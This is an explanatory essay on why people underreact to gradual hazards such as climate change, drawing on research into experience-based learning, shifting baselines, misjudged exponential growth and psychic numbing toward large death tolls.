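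With α at 0.2, anything learned before the change would have had almost no influence by then. Wright and Rakow suggest that some players had settled on a favourite machine and stopped paying much attention to the results. If people do the same with real hazards, a long safe period could keep them calm well after conditions have worsened, though slow trends are also hard to notice for other reasons.

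### Four states of knowledge

Outside the laboratory, people seldom have experience alone or description alone. Hertwig and Wulff therefore distinguish four states of knowledge, in which a person has a description of the risk, experience of it, both, or neither. Their main example is the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and one of Weber's examples is also a childhood vaccine.

A first-time parent knows a vaccine's risks only from description. Between 2 and 16 of every 10,000 vaccinated children have a seizure brought on by fever, and a parent who reads this is likely to overweight the risk. Rubella harms an estimated 320 to 1,800 unborn children for every 10,000 unvaccinated people exposed to it at a certain stage of pregnancy, compared with 3 to 54 among the vaccinated. If parents also read about the risk from the disease and overweight it too, the vaccine no longer seems especially dangerous.

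A doctor who ignores the statistics can judge the risk only from experience. The chance of seeing at least one seizure in n injections is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of a seizure after each injection. If p is 2 in 10,000, the doctor has to give 3,466 injections for an even chance of seeing a seizure and 23,024 to be 99% sure of seeing one, so most doctors will have seen none.

People who have both experience and a description of a risk often trust their experience more. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of syphilis, which had a rate of 10.8 cases per 100,000 people in the United States in 2018. If we assume for simplicity that one encounter with an infected person is enough to catch it, someone would need 6,418 partners to reach a 50% chance of infection. People who hear a warning about unprotected sex therefore weigh it against their memory of having come to no harm.

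Warnings have more effect if they come before the safe experiences. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues had people play a card game and gave them a description of the decks after 20, 40, 60 or 80 rounds. The later the description came, the less it influenced them. The players in Wright and Rakow's experiments also gained nothing from a running tally of each machine's wins and losses, but those who had been watching may have felt they already knew what it showed.

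In the fourth state, people have neither experience nor a description. When the first reports of COVID-19 appeared, researchers in Wuhan had no statistics and no previous cases, so they could only ask whether the new disease resembled one they knew. Experiments on the description–experience gap do not apply to this state, because they always give participants one or the other.

Weber treated climate change as a hazard that most people know from description, but they also have experience that bears on it. Someone who first heard about global warming at forty had four decades of mostly ordinary weather to weigh against the warning. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that such experience may help explain why early warnings about the climate had little effect.

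### Described dangers can frighten more

The gambling experiments pose a problem for Weber's argument, which depends on descriptions having a weak effect. In the experiments, people who read the odds give rare harms more weight than people who learn from experience. If climate change were simply a rare disaster that people knew from statistics, these results would predict too much concern about it, so description alone cannot explain the lack of fear.

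Weber partly anticipated this. She suggested that people overweight small probabilities on a pie chart because they spend about as much time looking at a thin slice as at a thick one. But she also noted that many householders decline subsidised flood insurance, as if they ignored a small described risk. Participants in an experiment have to look at the chart, whereas householders can throw away a leaflet about flood risk. The overweighting found in laboratories may therefore not occur when people are free to ignore the odds.

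Another answer is that many harms from climate change are likely rather than rare. According to prospect theory, people underweight high stated probabilities, so a description of a likely loss should affect them less than its probability warrants.

In *Climate Risk Communication*, Dutt and Gonzalez tested rare and likely losses in a game about carbon taxes. Their 87 students could pay a tax of $6 immediately or wait and risk a larger one. The later tax was $18 or $36, due in 10 or 60 years, with a probability of 20% or 80%. Students who waited earned interest on $5 in the meantime. One group read these terms, and the other learned them by pressing unlabelled buttons, with a delay of one second for each year.

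When the tax had a 20% probability, people waited in 71% of choices from experience and 68% of choices from description. At 80%, the figures were 34% and 40%. As the theory predicts, experience made people bolder about the unlikely tax and more cautious about the likely one, but the differences were very small.

The small difference at 20% may be due to the design. In three of the four problems with an unlikely tax, the interest made waiting clearly the better bet, so most students waited whether they had learned the terms from experience or description. In the fourth, with a $36 tax in 10 years, the average cost was $1.11 for waiting and $1 for paying immediately. In that problem, 66% waited after experience and 42% after description, a difference much closer to those in the gambling experiments.

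The problem most like climate change was an 80% chance of the $18 tax in 60 years. Of those who read a description of the risk, 77% chose to wait, compared with 43% of those who learned about it from experience. Waiting was the better choice, because after 60 years of interest they would lose only $1.59 if the tax came and gain $16.41 if it didn't. The result seems to support Weber, since a likely, distant harm worried the readers less than the people who had experienced it, but the readers may simply have understood the arithmetic better. The students who learned from experience typically pressed each button only once or twice.

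Description therefore tends to increase concern about unlikely harms and may reduce it for likely ones. Neither effect is large enough to explain why someone can read that serious warming is very probable and feel nothing. A long history of safe experience explains this better, and it fits the finding that warnings lose much of their effect when they come late.

### A gap without emotion

Weber presented the gap between experience and description as part of an argument about feeling. However, the updating rule contains no emotion, and a computer following it would also take too many chances with rare losses. The gap can arise even without this rule if people see too few outcomes.

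According to *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience*, people in sampling experiments draw about 11 to 19 times per problem, or 5 to 10 times from each option. The chance of never seeing an outcome with a probability of 5% is 77% after five draws and 60% after ten, and people who have never seen it cannot be expected to worry about it. In the carbon-tax problem with nearly equal options, 73% of the students who saw the $36 tax less often than its probability implied chose to wait. Only seven students saw it at least as often as its probability implied, and 29% of them chose to wait.

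Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, removed this source of error. They filled virtual urns with 20 balls, each marked with a sum of money, and had one group of students draw every ball without putting any back. These students therefore saw each outcome in exact proportion to its probability. The other group saw a description of the contents. The experimenters had already measured how much each student valued different sums, so they could separate how students weighted probabilities from a general dislike of risk.

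The students who read the descriptions overweighted rare outcomes, as in earlier research. Those who drew the balls overweighted them less, but there was no convincing sign that they underweighted outcomes with a probability of 5% or 10%. All the outcomes were gains, and people might respond differently to losses.

Aydogan and Gao also explain how a group can appear to underweight a rare outcome even if its members weight the frequencies they see just as readers weight stated probabilities. Suppose a prize has a probability of 10% and everyone draws five times. Half of them never see the prize, and the other half see it once, so to them it looks like a 20% chance. On the weighting curve estimated for the students who read descriptions, a 10% chance has a weight of about 14% and a 20% chance about 18%. The average weight in the sampling group is therefore (0 + 18)/2, or about 9%, so the group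 appears to underweight the 10% chance.

Small samples cannot explain the whole gap. *Probabilistic Representation Differences* cites several studies in which the gap remained after researchers had accounted for sample size. Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, propose that part of the gap comes from differences in how certain the information is. Someone who reads that the chance is 10% knows the odds, while someone who has seen one blank card in ten knows only what happened in ten draws. Their different choices may reflect a reasonable difference in confidence.

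*Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision* notes that people who learn from experience tend to overestimate how often rare events occur but still underweight them when they choose, so their frequency estimates do not explain the gap either. This resembles the main puzzle about gradual hazards, which is that people accept that a danger is serious but do little about it. In the experiments, the pattern appears with small sums of money and no obvious fear to suppress.

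In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011), students chose between two coloured doors, one worth 20 points and the other worth either 0 or 40 with equal probability. Another pair of doors carried the same amounts as losses. The students also made the same choices from written descriptions. When they had learned the outcomes from experience, they gambled more for gains than for losses. When they chose from descriptions, the pattern reversed, at least in the first experiment.

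In that experiment, students saw the result of each door immediately but never saw the results of the described gambles, so choosing a door may have been more exciting. The second experiment therefore taught students about the doors first and then tested them without showing any results. The gap remained, so immediate excitement is unlikely to have caused it. Feelings students attached to the doors during training could still have influenced their choices.

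The door results also show that it is hard to generalise about common outcomes. Experience made these students more willing to gamble for gains, but in Weber's card problems with 50% chances it mostly made people less willing. Experience also made the students more cautious with losses, which agrees with Weber's view of how people learn to avoid harm.

In Damasio's card game, patients with brain damage kept choosing the dangerous decks. He explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that good and bad outcomes leave bodily reactions attached to each option, and that these reactions guide later choices before the person has worked out the odds. The most direct test is to measure bodily arousal while people learn. If learning from experience depends on these reactions, arousal should rise just before a bad choice.

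Wright and Rakow measured skin conductance in the two seconds before each choice between their money machines. In the first 40 rounds, arousal was higher before people chose the worse machine, but this relation disappeared when the analysis allowed for how long they had been playing. It was also absent after the machines changed, and throughout a second study with another 36 people and 200 rounds. The players learned anyway. Losses caused more arousal than wins in the first study but less in the second.

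These studies were small and had low stakes. The players also saw what the other machine would have paid, so they could do well just by switching whenever that machine would have paid more. The results do not rule out bodily markers in decisions about serious harm. But Fernie and Tunney's work also casts doubt on such markers, because they found no difference in arousal before good and bad choices in Damasio's own game, although their participants played well.

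The patients may have had trouble abandoning a preference they had already formed, rather than lacking fear. In the original game, the heavy losses came late in the bad decks, so players first learned that those decks were good. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that this no longer happened, patients with similar damage did about as well as healthy people. Damasio's group replied that a bodily alarm could be what makes people abandon such a preference.

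The experiments therefore support part of Weber's second claim. How people learn about a risk changes what they choose, and uneventful experience makes rare harms easy to disregard. The experiments do not settle whether experience of harm also produces more fear, because most of them did not measure fear and their losses were too small to cause much of it.

### Floods, crashes and volcanoes

People who have lived through a serious hazard provide better evidence. A review of natural hazard research, cited by Hertwig and Wulff, found that personal experience, or the lack of it, was "a strong factor in risk perception". Perceived risk is not the same as worry, but changes in behaviour suggest that such experience has an effect.

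One study followed young drivers and counted rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns. After a severe collision, drivers made significantly fewer of these for at least two months. Their risky driving increased again in the third month but stayed below its earlier level. Drivers who had not crashed also became gradually more careful, so some of the lasting improvement probably came from practice. Among those who had been injured, distress could remain high for up to three years. Some drivers may therefore have returned to riskier habits while still distressed, so the increase does not prove that their fear had gone.

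Communities can forget in a similar way. Fanta and colleagues studied how 1,300 settlements responded to major floods. After a flood, people moved to safer ground, but by the second generation they were moving back towards the river. Most of those who returned had not seen the flood. Caution faded as the witnesses died, and stories of the disaster did not replace the experience. People may also have returned because riverside land is useful for farming and trade, or because a growing population had nowhere else to build.

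People can stay calm despite very clear warnings when the harm has not happened in living memory. Nearly 800,000 people live in the most dangerous zone around Vesuvius, which last erupted in March 1944. Volcanologists have warned them, and the authorities have offered them money to move. Hertwig and Wulff illustrate the residents' experience with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from a run of identical results. After n safe days, the estimated chance that the next day will be safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For someone who has lived there for 20 years, this is more than 0.999.

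The same formula puts the chance that the next m days will all be safe at (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is only about one half for another 20 years. Neither figure is a forecast, because the formula uses no information about volcanoes. But comparing them shows how someone can be right to feel safe every morning and still be in considerable danger over a lifetime.

South Korea shows both effects of experience. Between 1984 and March 2020, North Korea carried out 147 missile tests, and many South Koreans stopped paying attention to them. Yet the country responded to COVID-19 faster than most. Many observers attributed this to lessons from the 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, which the authorities had handled badly. In that case the lesson lasted five years, but governments can preserve it in plans and testing systems after most citizens have stopped worrying.

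Weber expected people to become more concerned about climate change eventually, as they experienced its harms. If other efforts failed, she wrote, the problem was "ultimately self-corrective", because growing personal evidence of warming would teach and motivate people, though perhaps too late. She added in a note that this would happen only if the public connected the disaster they experienced with global warming.

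A driver who has crashed knows what happened, but a flooded household has to accept an explanation from climate scientists before the flood can change its view of warming. This may explain why flood victims in the research Weber mentioned in 2010 were no more concerned about climate change than other people. Research on natural hazards does not settle whether experiencing them raises concern about climate change, because someone can become much more afraid of floods without becoming more afraid of climate change. The rise in worry that Gallup recorded between 2011 and 2026 fits Weber's prediction, but politics and media coverage also changed in those years.

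Even when people make the connection, a single disaster may affect them only briefly. If the yearly chance of a flood rises from 5% to 20%, the chance of seven quiet years in a row falls from 70% to 21%, so under the updating rule most households would be alarmed most of the time. Experience would eventually correct their lack of concern, as Weber predicted, but only after floods had become common. Between floods, they would still tend to underestimate the new danger, since its expected cost would have risen to 20 a year.

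Successful protection can also lead people to underestimate a danger, because they no longer experience it. Few parents in countries with long-standing vaccination programmes have seen measles, and some conclude that it is nothing to worry about. In the first half of 2019, 182 countries recorded 364,808 measles cases, the highest figure since 2006. A community with good flood defences may likewise stop experiencing the floods that persuaded it to build them.

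Delay is a greater obstacle for gradual hazards. For many years, most smokers have no more sign of lung cancer than people who have never smoked. Their risk of dying from it then rises steeply with age. By the time they or their friends fall ill, they have already done much of the damage. Weber's prediction is therefore most plausible for harms that are frequent, easy to recognise and quick to follow their cause. Climate change meets these conditions poorly, so her warning that people may learn too late is better supported than her confidence in how well they will learn.

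## Why slow change is hard to notice

Experience can teach people about a worsening hazard only if they notice it getting worse. When change is slow, ordinary variation from year to year may be much larger than the trend. People may also compare the present with recent years, when conditions had already changed. If growth compounds, they may expect it to continue at its present pace and be unprepared when it speeds up.

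### A trend hidden in ordinary variation

Suppose winters in a town warm by 0.03 °C a year, and individual winters vary around this trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, so about two-thirds of them fall within 1.5 °C of it. If the variation follows a bell curve and each winter is independent, a winter has a 44% chance of being colder than the one ten years earlier. It has a 24% chance of being colder than the one 50 years earlier, even though the trend has added 1.5 °C over that time. Someone who compares two remembered winters can easily conclude that nothing has changed.

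Averages show the change more reliably than single winters do. A ten-winter average would be colder than one from half a century earlier only about 1% of the time. But people do not experience averages, so to detect the change they have to keep records or trust someone who does.

In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues cite a survey in Florida in which many residents could not detect temperature increases over five years. Residents' existing beliefs and party affiliation influenced their sense of risk more than the actual temperature change did.

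Liu's group wanted to know whether a different kind of record would make a slow trend easier to see. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the group's account of the project for general readers, traces the idea to Princeton, New Jersey, where Grace Liu was an undergraduate. The town had escaped dramatic floods and fires, but she learned from long-term residents and newspaper archives that skating on the local lake had declined sharply over the past century, which residents felt as a loss. Whether a lake freezes over can be recorded as a yes or no for each winter.

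In the first experiment, 799 Americans read about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Each then saw one graph covering 1939 to 2019. Half the graphs showed each winter's average temperature, and the other half showed whether the lake had frozen completely. The researchers matched each temperature graph with a lake graph that had the same correlation with the year, at levels from 0.1 to 0.7. Over 80 years, the warming town described above would have a correlation of about 0.42, near the middle of that range.

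Participants rated how much climate change had affected the town, how much its temperature had changed, and how much the frequency of freezing had changed. In a later experiment, 247 people did the same with records from five real lakes. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Rating | Invented town: temperature graph | Invented town: lake graph | Real lakes: temperature graph | Real lakes: lake graph |
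|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of climate change | 6.6 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Change in temperature | 6.6 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Change in freezing | 6.4 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 8.0 |

The difference in the first row for the invented town is moderate, at about 0.4 of a standard deviation. People who saw only the lake record thought the temperature had changed more than people who saw the temperatures themselves did.

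The result held in a repeat of the first experiment with 440 people and in a control experiment with 301 people, in which the temperature graph included a trend line. Failure to spot the upward slope therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

The experiment with real lakes is weaker evidence about the effect of the display. The researchers chose the five lakes with the strongest trends in freezing from 20 candidates, then looked up the temperatures at those places. They did not describe matching the correlations this time, so the lake graphs may have shown clearer trends than the temperature graphs.

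### The illusion of a sudden break

Liu and colleagues suspected that people saw a sudden break in the lake record. The invented records had no such break, because the chance of freezing fell at a steady rate. In another experiment, with 398 people, 73% of those who saw a lake graph reported a point where the pattern changed markedly, compared with 56% of those who saw a temperature graph. The lake viewers also agreed more closely on the year of the change.

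To explain this, the researchers built a statistical model of a person searching for a break. It assumes that the data follow one distribution up to year i and another afterwards, and uses Bayes' rule to find how probable each year is as the location of the break:

P(break at i | data) ∝ P(data | break at i) × P(break at i).

Before the data come in, every year is equally probable. For the lake, the chance of freezing switches from θ₁ to θ₂ at the break. For temperature, the average of a bell curve switches from μ₁ to μ₂, while its variance σ² stays the same. A winter of temperature x then has a likelihood proportional to

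exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²).

If the variance σ² is large, a winter some distance from the average is still fairly likely, so a small shift in the average looks like ordinary variation. A shift is harder to mistake for ordinary variation in the lake record, which has no separate variance. The chance of freezing determines how much variation to expect, so a long run of unfrozen winters must be either luck or a change in that chance.

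The researchers ran the model on 30 pairs of invented records. It concentrated its probability on fewer years for the lake records than for the temperature records. When they set the temperature variance at 1, which was 2.6 times too low, the probability for the temperature records became more concentrated on particular years. This supports their explanation that people attribute gradual shifts in temperature to variance.

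The model described as optimal is optimal only for data that contain a single sudden break. It does not allow for a steady trend, so it has to place a break somewhere. The simulations explain why a break is easier to locate in a lake record, but not why someone would believe in a break when a steady decline fits the record better.

The illusion also seems to account for only a small part of the lake graph's higher ratings. Among people who reported a break, the average rating of climate change's effect was 7.95 for the lake graph and 7.21 for the temperature graph. Among the rest, it was 6.95 and 6.53. If the temperature viewers had reported breaks as often as the lake viewers did, with the ratings in each group unchanged, their overall average would have risen from 6.91 to 7.03, compared with 7.68 for the lake viewers. On this rough calculation, seeing a break explains about 15% of the difference.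 The true share could be larger, because a yes-or-no question does not capture how abrupt the break looked. It could also be smaller, because people who already thought the town was badly affected may have been more willing to report a break.

Liu and colleagues accept that other factors probably contribute. A graph with only two values takes less effort to read, and a lake where nobody can skate may arouse more feeling than a temperature. To test the second possibility, they showed 200 people the same yes-or-no data, labelled either "froze" and "did not freeze" or above and below 29 °F. The wording made some difference when the trend was unclear, but when it was clear, people judged the effect of climate change about the same with either set of labels.

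### Whether the lake graph is accurate

Grist, an environmental news site, quotes Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers: "We are not hoodwinking people." According to the article, both charts represent the same amount of warming. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), the published version of the study, recommends the method as a way to improve communication "while maintaining scientific accuracy".

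Every point on the lake graph is correct, but most people who looked at it wrongly concluded that the lake had changed suddenly. Someone who thinks the lake changed abruptly in the 1980s may assume that it has since settled into a new state, when the decline is continuing.

Their higher ratings of the effect of climate change are not necessarily mistaken, because the question has no correct answer on a scale from 1 to 10. Two changes can also have the same correlation with time but differ in importance. When the chance of freezing falls in a straight line through 50%, its correlation with the year is roughly 0.58 times the total fall. A correlation of 0.47, as in one of the pairs, therefore means the lake went from freezing in about nine winters out of ten to about one in ten. In the matching temperature graph, the trend accounts for only 22% of the variance (0.47²). A reasonable person could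 decide, without being under any illusion, that a town which had almost lost its skating was more affected than a town with somewhat milder winters.

A yes-or-no record also depends on its cutoff. The lake has a natural one, because water freezes at a particular temperature. But if winters in a colder town warmed from −12 °C to −10 °C, its lake would still freeze every year and the graph would show no change. A campaigner could also choose a cutoff that made a small trend look dramatic. Printing the temperatures beside the lake record would reduce both dangers, though it might also weaken the record's effect.

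Liu and colleagues measured how large people judged the change to be, not how much it worried them, and left later research to test whether such graphs lead to action. Participants also saw 80 years of data in one sitting, whereas residents of a real town see one winter at a time and may have forgotten the early ones.

### A moving sense of normal

A shifting baseline is a sense of what is normal that changes with the conditions people use it to judge. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome" in 1995, and conservationists have since used the idea to explain how people come to accept the loss of species. The baseline can shift between generations, when young people take a depleted sea as normal. It can also shift much faster, within one person's memory.

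In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) estimated how fast people stop finding unusual temperatures remarkable. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts made by 12.8 million people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted the posts that mentioned weather in each county and week, assuming that people comment more on temperatures they find unusual. They compared each week's temperature with the average for the same place and time of year in 1981–1990.

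Some counties had warmed a good deal since the 1980s at certain times of year, while others had warmed little or cooled. This let the researchers test whether the same unusual temperature drew fewer comments in places that had recently had several years of it. They controlled for rain, cloud, humidity, the number of Twitter users, and lasting differences between counties and seasons.

In cold weather, people posted more about the weather when it was colder than the old average. But where the same week had been unusually cold for more than five years in a row, they no longer posted more. Unusual heat in hot, humid weather seemed to lose its novelty even faster, although the estimates were less precise. When the researchers included dry heat, the effect of heat on posting was smaller and much more uncertain. The evidence is therefore better for cold than for heat, which is a weakness in a study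 of global warming.

From the cold-weather results, Moore and colleagues concluded that people judge weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, with the most weight on two to four years earlier. To see what this does to a trend, take the town that warms by 0.03 °C a year and give those seven years equal weight. If T(t) is the trend temperature in year t, the baseline is

B(t) = [T(t − 2) + T(t − 3) + … + T(t − 8)] / 7.

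The middle of that period is five years ago, so the baseline is five years out of date, and

T(t) − B(t) = 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 °C.

| Years since warming began | Total warming | Warming relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 °C | 0.15 °C |
| 25 | 0.75 °C | 0.15 °C |
| 50 | 1.5 °C | 0.15 °C |

The difference stops growing after eight years of warming. The updating rule for impressions of risk gives the same 0.15 °C when α is 0.2. In both cases, people respond to how fast the temperature is changing, not how far it has risen. If warming doubled to 0.06 °C a year, the difference would rise to 0.3 °C and stay there. Putting more weight on the most recent years, as Moore's estimates do, would make the difference smaller.

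Ordinary variation makes a difference of 0.15 °C almost impossible to notice. With the standard deviation of 1.5 °C used earlier, 46% of winters would be colder than the moving baseline. After 50 years, only 16% would be colder than a normal winter from before the warming began. A resident who remembered those early winters well would find most recent ones mild, but one who remembered only the last decade would find nearly as many cold as warm.

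Moore and colleagues did a similar calculation for the continental United States, using 40 simulations of the 21st century under a scenario with very high emissions. Temperatures rose enormously relative to 1981–2010, but they were usually only slightly above the moving baseline, and in 26% of years they were below it. This projection assumes that people will keep adjusting at the same speed in temperatures far beyond any in the study, and the researchers warned that people might respond differently.

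The researchers also thought that storms, fires and floods might be harder to get used to than a warm week. Their measure is limited because people may stop posting about the heat when the subject bores their followers, even if they still think it abnormal. Media organisations wrote less than 5% of the posts in a sample the researchers inspected, but news coverage could still influence what other people thought worth posting.

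In a preliminary analysis, belief in climate change was related to how unusual a county's recent temperatures were compared with the moving baseline, even after the researchers allowed for warming since the 1980s. They called for more research on this relationship and on support for climate policy.

### When people stop remarking on the harm

If people no longer comment on extreme temperatures, they may have adapted by buying air conditioners or better coats, or by changing when they go outside, so that the weather harms them less. In that case their silence would be good news. Alternatively, the weather may be just as unpleasant as before, but less surprising.

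To choose between these explanations, Moore and colleagues analysed the mood of posts that did not mention weather, using two programs that score text for positive and negative language. People wrote more negatively in unusually cold weather and in unusual humid heat. This effect remained after five to ten years of the same conditions, when people no longer commented more than usual on the temperatures. They found no evidence that people's mood had adapted over the 15 years they examined.

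They called this a "boiling frog" effect, after the frog that supposedly stays in slowly heated water until it dies. The story is apocryphal, as they acknowledged, and a healthy frog that can leave will climb out as the water warms.

The mood of a post is a crude measure of harm. Air conditioning could prevent many deaths from heat without making people happier on hot days, and the study would not measure that benefit. People who post their location on Twitter may also differ from the people heat harms most, such as the elderly. Still, the results are good evidence that people can stop remarking on a condition while it continues to affect them.

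Moore's study complicates the idea that gradual hazards arouse little feeling because they give people few bad experiences. In the study, people kept having bad experiences and kept feeling bad, but they lost the sense that anything unusual was happening. Someone who is irritable every August and thinks August has always been like this has no reason to connect the irritation with a changing climate.

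### Compounding growth

People can also misjudge future change. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to continue trends in scatterplots and found that they extended straight lines precisely and with little bias. Someone who sees a graph of steady warming should therefore be able to continue it correctly. People have difficulty with exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period.

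Willem Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria published the classic demonstration, *Misperception of exponential growth*, in 1975. A typical series of yearly values was 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the value five years later should be about 22,000. Ninety percent of participants gave less than half the correct value.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, restated the model that fitted these answers. If the true series grows as e^(bx), where x is the number of years and b sets the rate of growth, people continue it as if each year multiplied the last value by

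αe^(βb).

A perfect forecaster would have α = 1 and β = 1. For most people reading numbers, β was about 0.2, and for those reading graphs it was about 0.04. In the series above, b is 1. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the forecast for five years after the last value is 148 × e^(0.2 × 5), or about 400. With β at 0.04, it is about 180.

Psychologists often say that people treat exponential growth as linear, which is a fair approximation. But according to the fitted values, people reading numbers can give forecasts below even a straight line through the last two points. That line adds the last yearly increase of 93 five more times and reaches 613.

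Timmers and Wagenaar found another problem with the linear explanation when they gave 35 students shrinking series. Population growth, for example, can be shown as a fall in the land available per person. Turned around this way, the earlier series would run 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and should reach about 3 five years later. Linear extrapolation would take it far below zero, but the students' forecasts were usually too high. They were still much closer to the correct values than forecasts for rising series, and the best quarter of the students were about right. With typical values from the experiment, the model gives a forecast of about 10 for this series. Shrinking series may be easier because most of the change has already happened in the figures people see.

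Giving people more data does not help them extrapolate exponential growth, according to a later paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. However, *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) reports a much smaller bias when people were told how long a quantity took to double than when they were told its growth rate.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) tested how well people perceive the growth of a real danger, COVID-19, in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. They ran three online studies of Americans in the second half of March 2020, when cases were doubling about every three days. In the first, people guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose almost in a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated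 the growth by 45.7% on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did, which the researchers linked to President Trump's remarks playing down the virus.

In the second study, some participants first read a short warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that cases were doubling every three days. They guessed more accurately and supported social distancing more than participants who had not read it. But the warning also contained alarming news about the virus, which could have increased support by itself.

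The third study dealt with this by telling everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. Participants then forecast the number 15 days later, after five doublings, so the correct answer was 32 times the current figure. One group went straight to the final number, while the other worked towards it in steps of three days. The second group's final forecasts were 173% higher, and its members were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. Since both groups had the same facts and neither had any new experience of harm, the difference came from deliberately working through what those facts implied.

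Such calculation does not become automatic, even in a pandemic. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* describes an experiment in which 122 people living through COVID-19 greatly underestimated the growth shown in ordinary graphs. Their forecasts were close to correct when the graphs used a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, so exponential growth appears as a straight line.

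Underestimating compound growth can explain calm about a gradual hazard only if the hazard compounds, so it cannot explain calm about a temperature that rises by the same amount each year. If yearly damage starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, it will reach 438 after 50 years, but someone who expects it to rise by 3 units every year will forecast 250. People who compare each year with recent years will get no warning of this, because each year's damage is always about 16% above the average from two to eight years earlier.

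In March 2020, anyone who forecast linear growth in COVID-19 cases could discover the mistake within two weeks. By contrast, if damage starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, it reaches 134 after ten years, while a linear forecast that adds 3 each year gives 130. Ordinary variation could easily hide that difference, so the linear forecast would seem correct for the first decade.

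## Why large numbers move people so little

A correct forecast of a slow trend is still a number, such as a count of expected deaths. Paul Slovic argues that such numbers arouse little feeling, however large they are, and calls the effect psychic numbing. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), he asked why people who go to great lengths to rescue one stranger have repeatedly ignored genocide. The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi noticed the same limit in himself when he thought about nuclear war. He said he would risk his life for one suffering man, but "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million."

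According to Slovic, feeling depends on attention and mental images, and a bare number produces little of either. The writer Annie Dillard told her seven-year-old daughter how hard it was to imagine the 138,000 people who drowned in Bangladesh in April 1991. The girl thought it was easy: "Lots and lots of dots in blue water." She would presumably have pictured much the same for 50,000 deaths, just as people seem to picture an electric shock the same way however likely it is.

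### A curve that flattens

If every life has equal value, saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one:

V(N) = N.

Slovic also considers a steeper curve, on which very large losses count for more than this because they threaten the survival of a whole community. He thinks people's feelings follow neither curve. In the 19th century, E. H. Weber found that people notice a change in a stimulus only if it is a large enough percentage of what was already there. S. S. Stevens later found that the strength of many sensations fits a power function,

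F(N) = N^β,

where β is usually less than 1. In some studies of brightness β is 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. The table applies the same value to deaths, purely as an illustration.

| Lives at stake | Value if all lives count equally | Feeling if β = 0.5 | Feeling per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
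| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

On this curve, the 88th life adds about a twentieth as much feeling as the first. Slovic writes that people would hardly feel the difference between saving 87 lives and saving 88.

A curve like this would be especially unhelpful with a gradual hazard. Suppose a pollutant kills 1,000 people every year and someone follows the running total. The first year's deaths would add 31.6 units of feeling, but the tenth year's would add only 5.1, although just as many people died. This is an inference from the curve, since the experiments mostly presented a single total.

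In a 1997 experiment, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. The second answer would have stayed at 9,000 if people had cared only about the number of lives saved, and risen to 174,000 if they had cared only about the proportion. They seem to have given some weight to both.

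Slovic's group found that students supported an airport safety measure more strongly when told it would save 98% of 150 lives at risk than when told it would save 150 lives. Even saving 85% of the 150 received more support than saving 150 lives. Slovic's explanation is that 98% is obviously close to the maximum, while 150 lives is good but hard to place on any scale.

Large numbers may move people so little less because people are numb to them than because they don't know what to compare them to. Either way, harm is easier to overlook when it is spread widely. Ten deaths are a catastrophe in a village of 200 but seem negligible in a country of many millions.

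### One child or eight

Even on a flattening curve, feeling keeps rising with the number of deaths. In the table, a million deaths arouse a thousand times as much feeling as one, which does not fit indifference to genocide. Slovic therefore proposed that feeling can fall as the number of victims grows, and called this the collapse of compassion.

His main evidence came from studies that Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov published in 2005. They asked people to contribute to life-saving treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight. The treatment cost 1.5 million Israeli shekels (about $300,000) in both cases. People gave far more to a child presented alone than to the group, and participants in a separate study felt more distress about the single child.

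When Kogut and Ritov asked people to choose between helping one child in a group of eight and helping the other seven, 69% chose the seven. People can evidently take numbers into account when they have two cases to compare, but they usually hear about disasters one at a time.

### Rokia and the millions

The best-known experiments on this subject compare a single named person with statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), an experimenter paid people on a Pennsylvania campus five one-dollar bills to fill in a survey about technology. Each person then received a letter about hunger in Africa and could put any of the money in an envelope for the charity Save the Children.

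Some charity letters included a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave figures, including the more than 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed food immediately. The tendency to give more to an identified person like Rokia than to people described by statistics is called the identifiable victim effect.

The researchers also tried to make people think more analytically. In the first experiment, half the participants read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. In another, before participants saw the letter, they either did simple arithmetic or described their feelings about words such as "baby".

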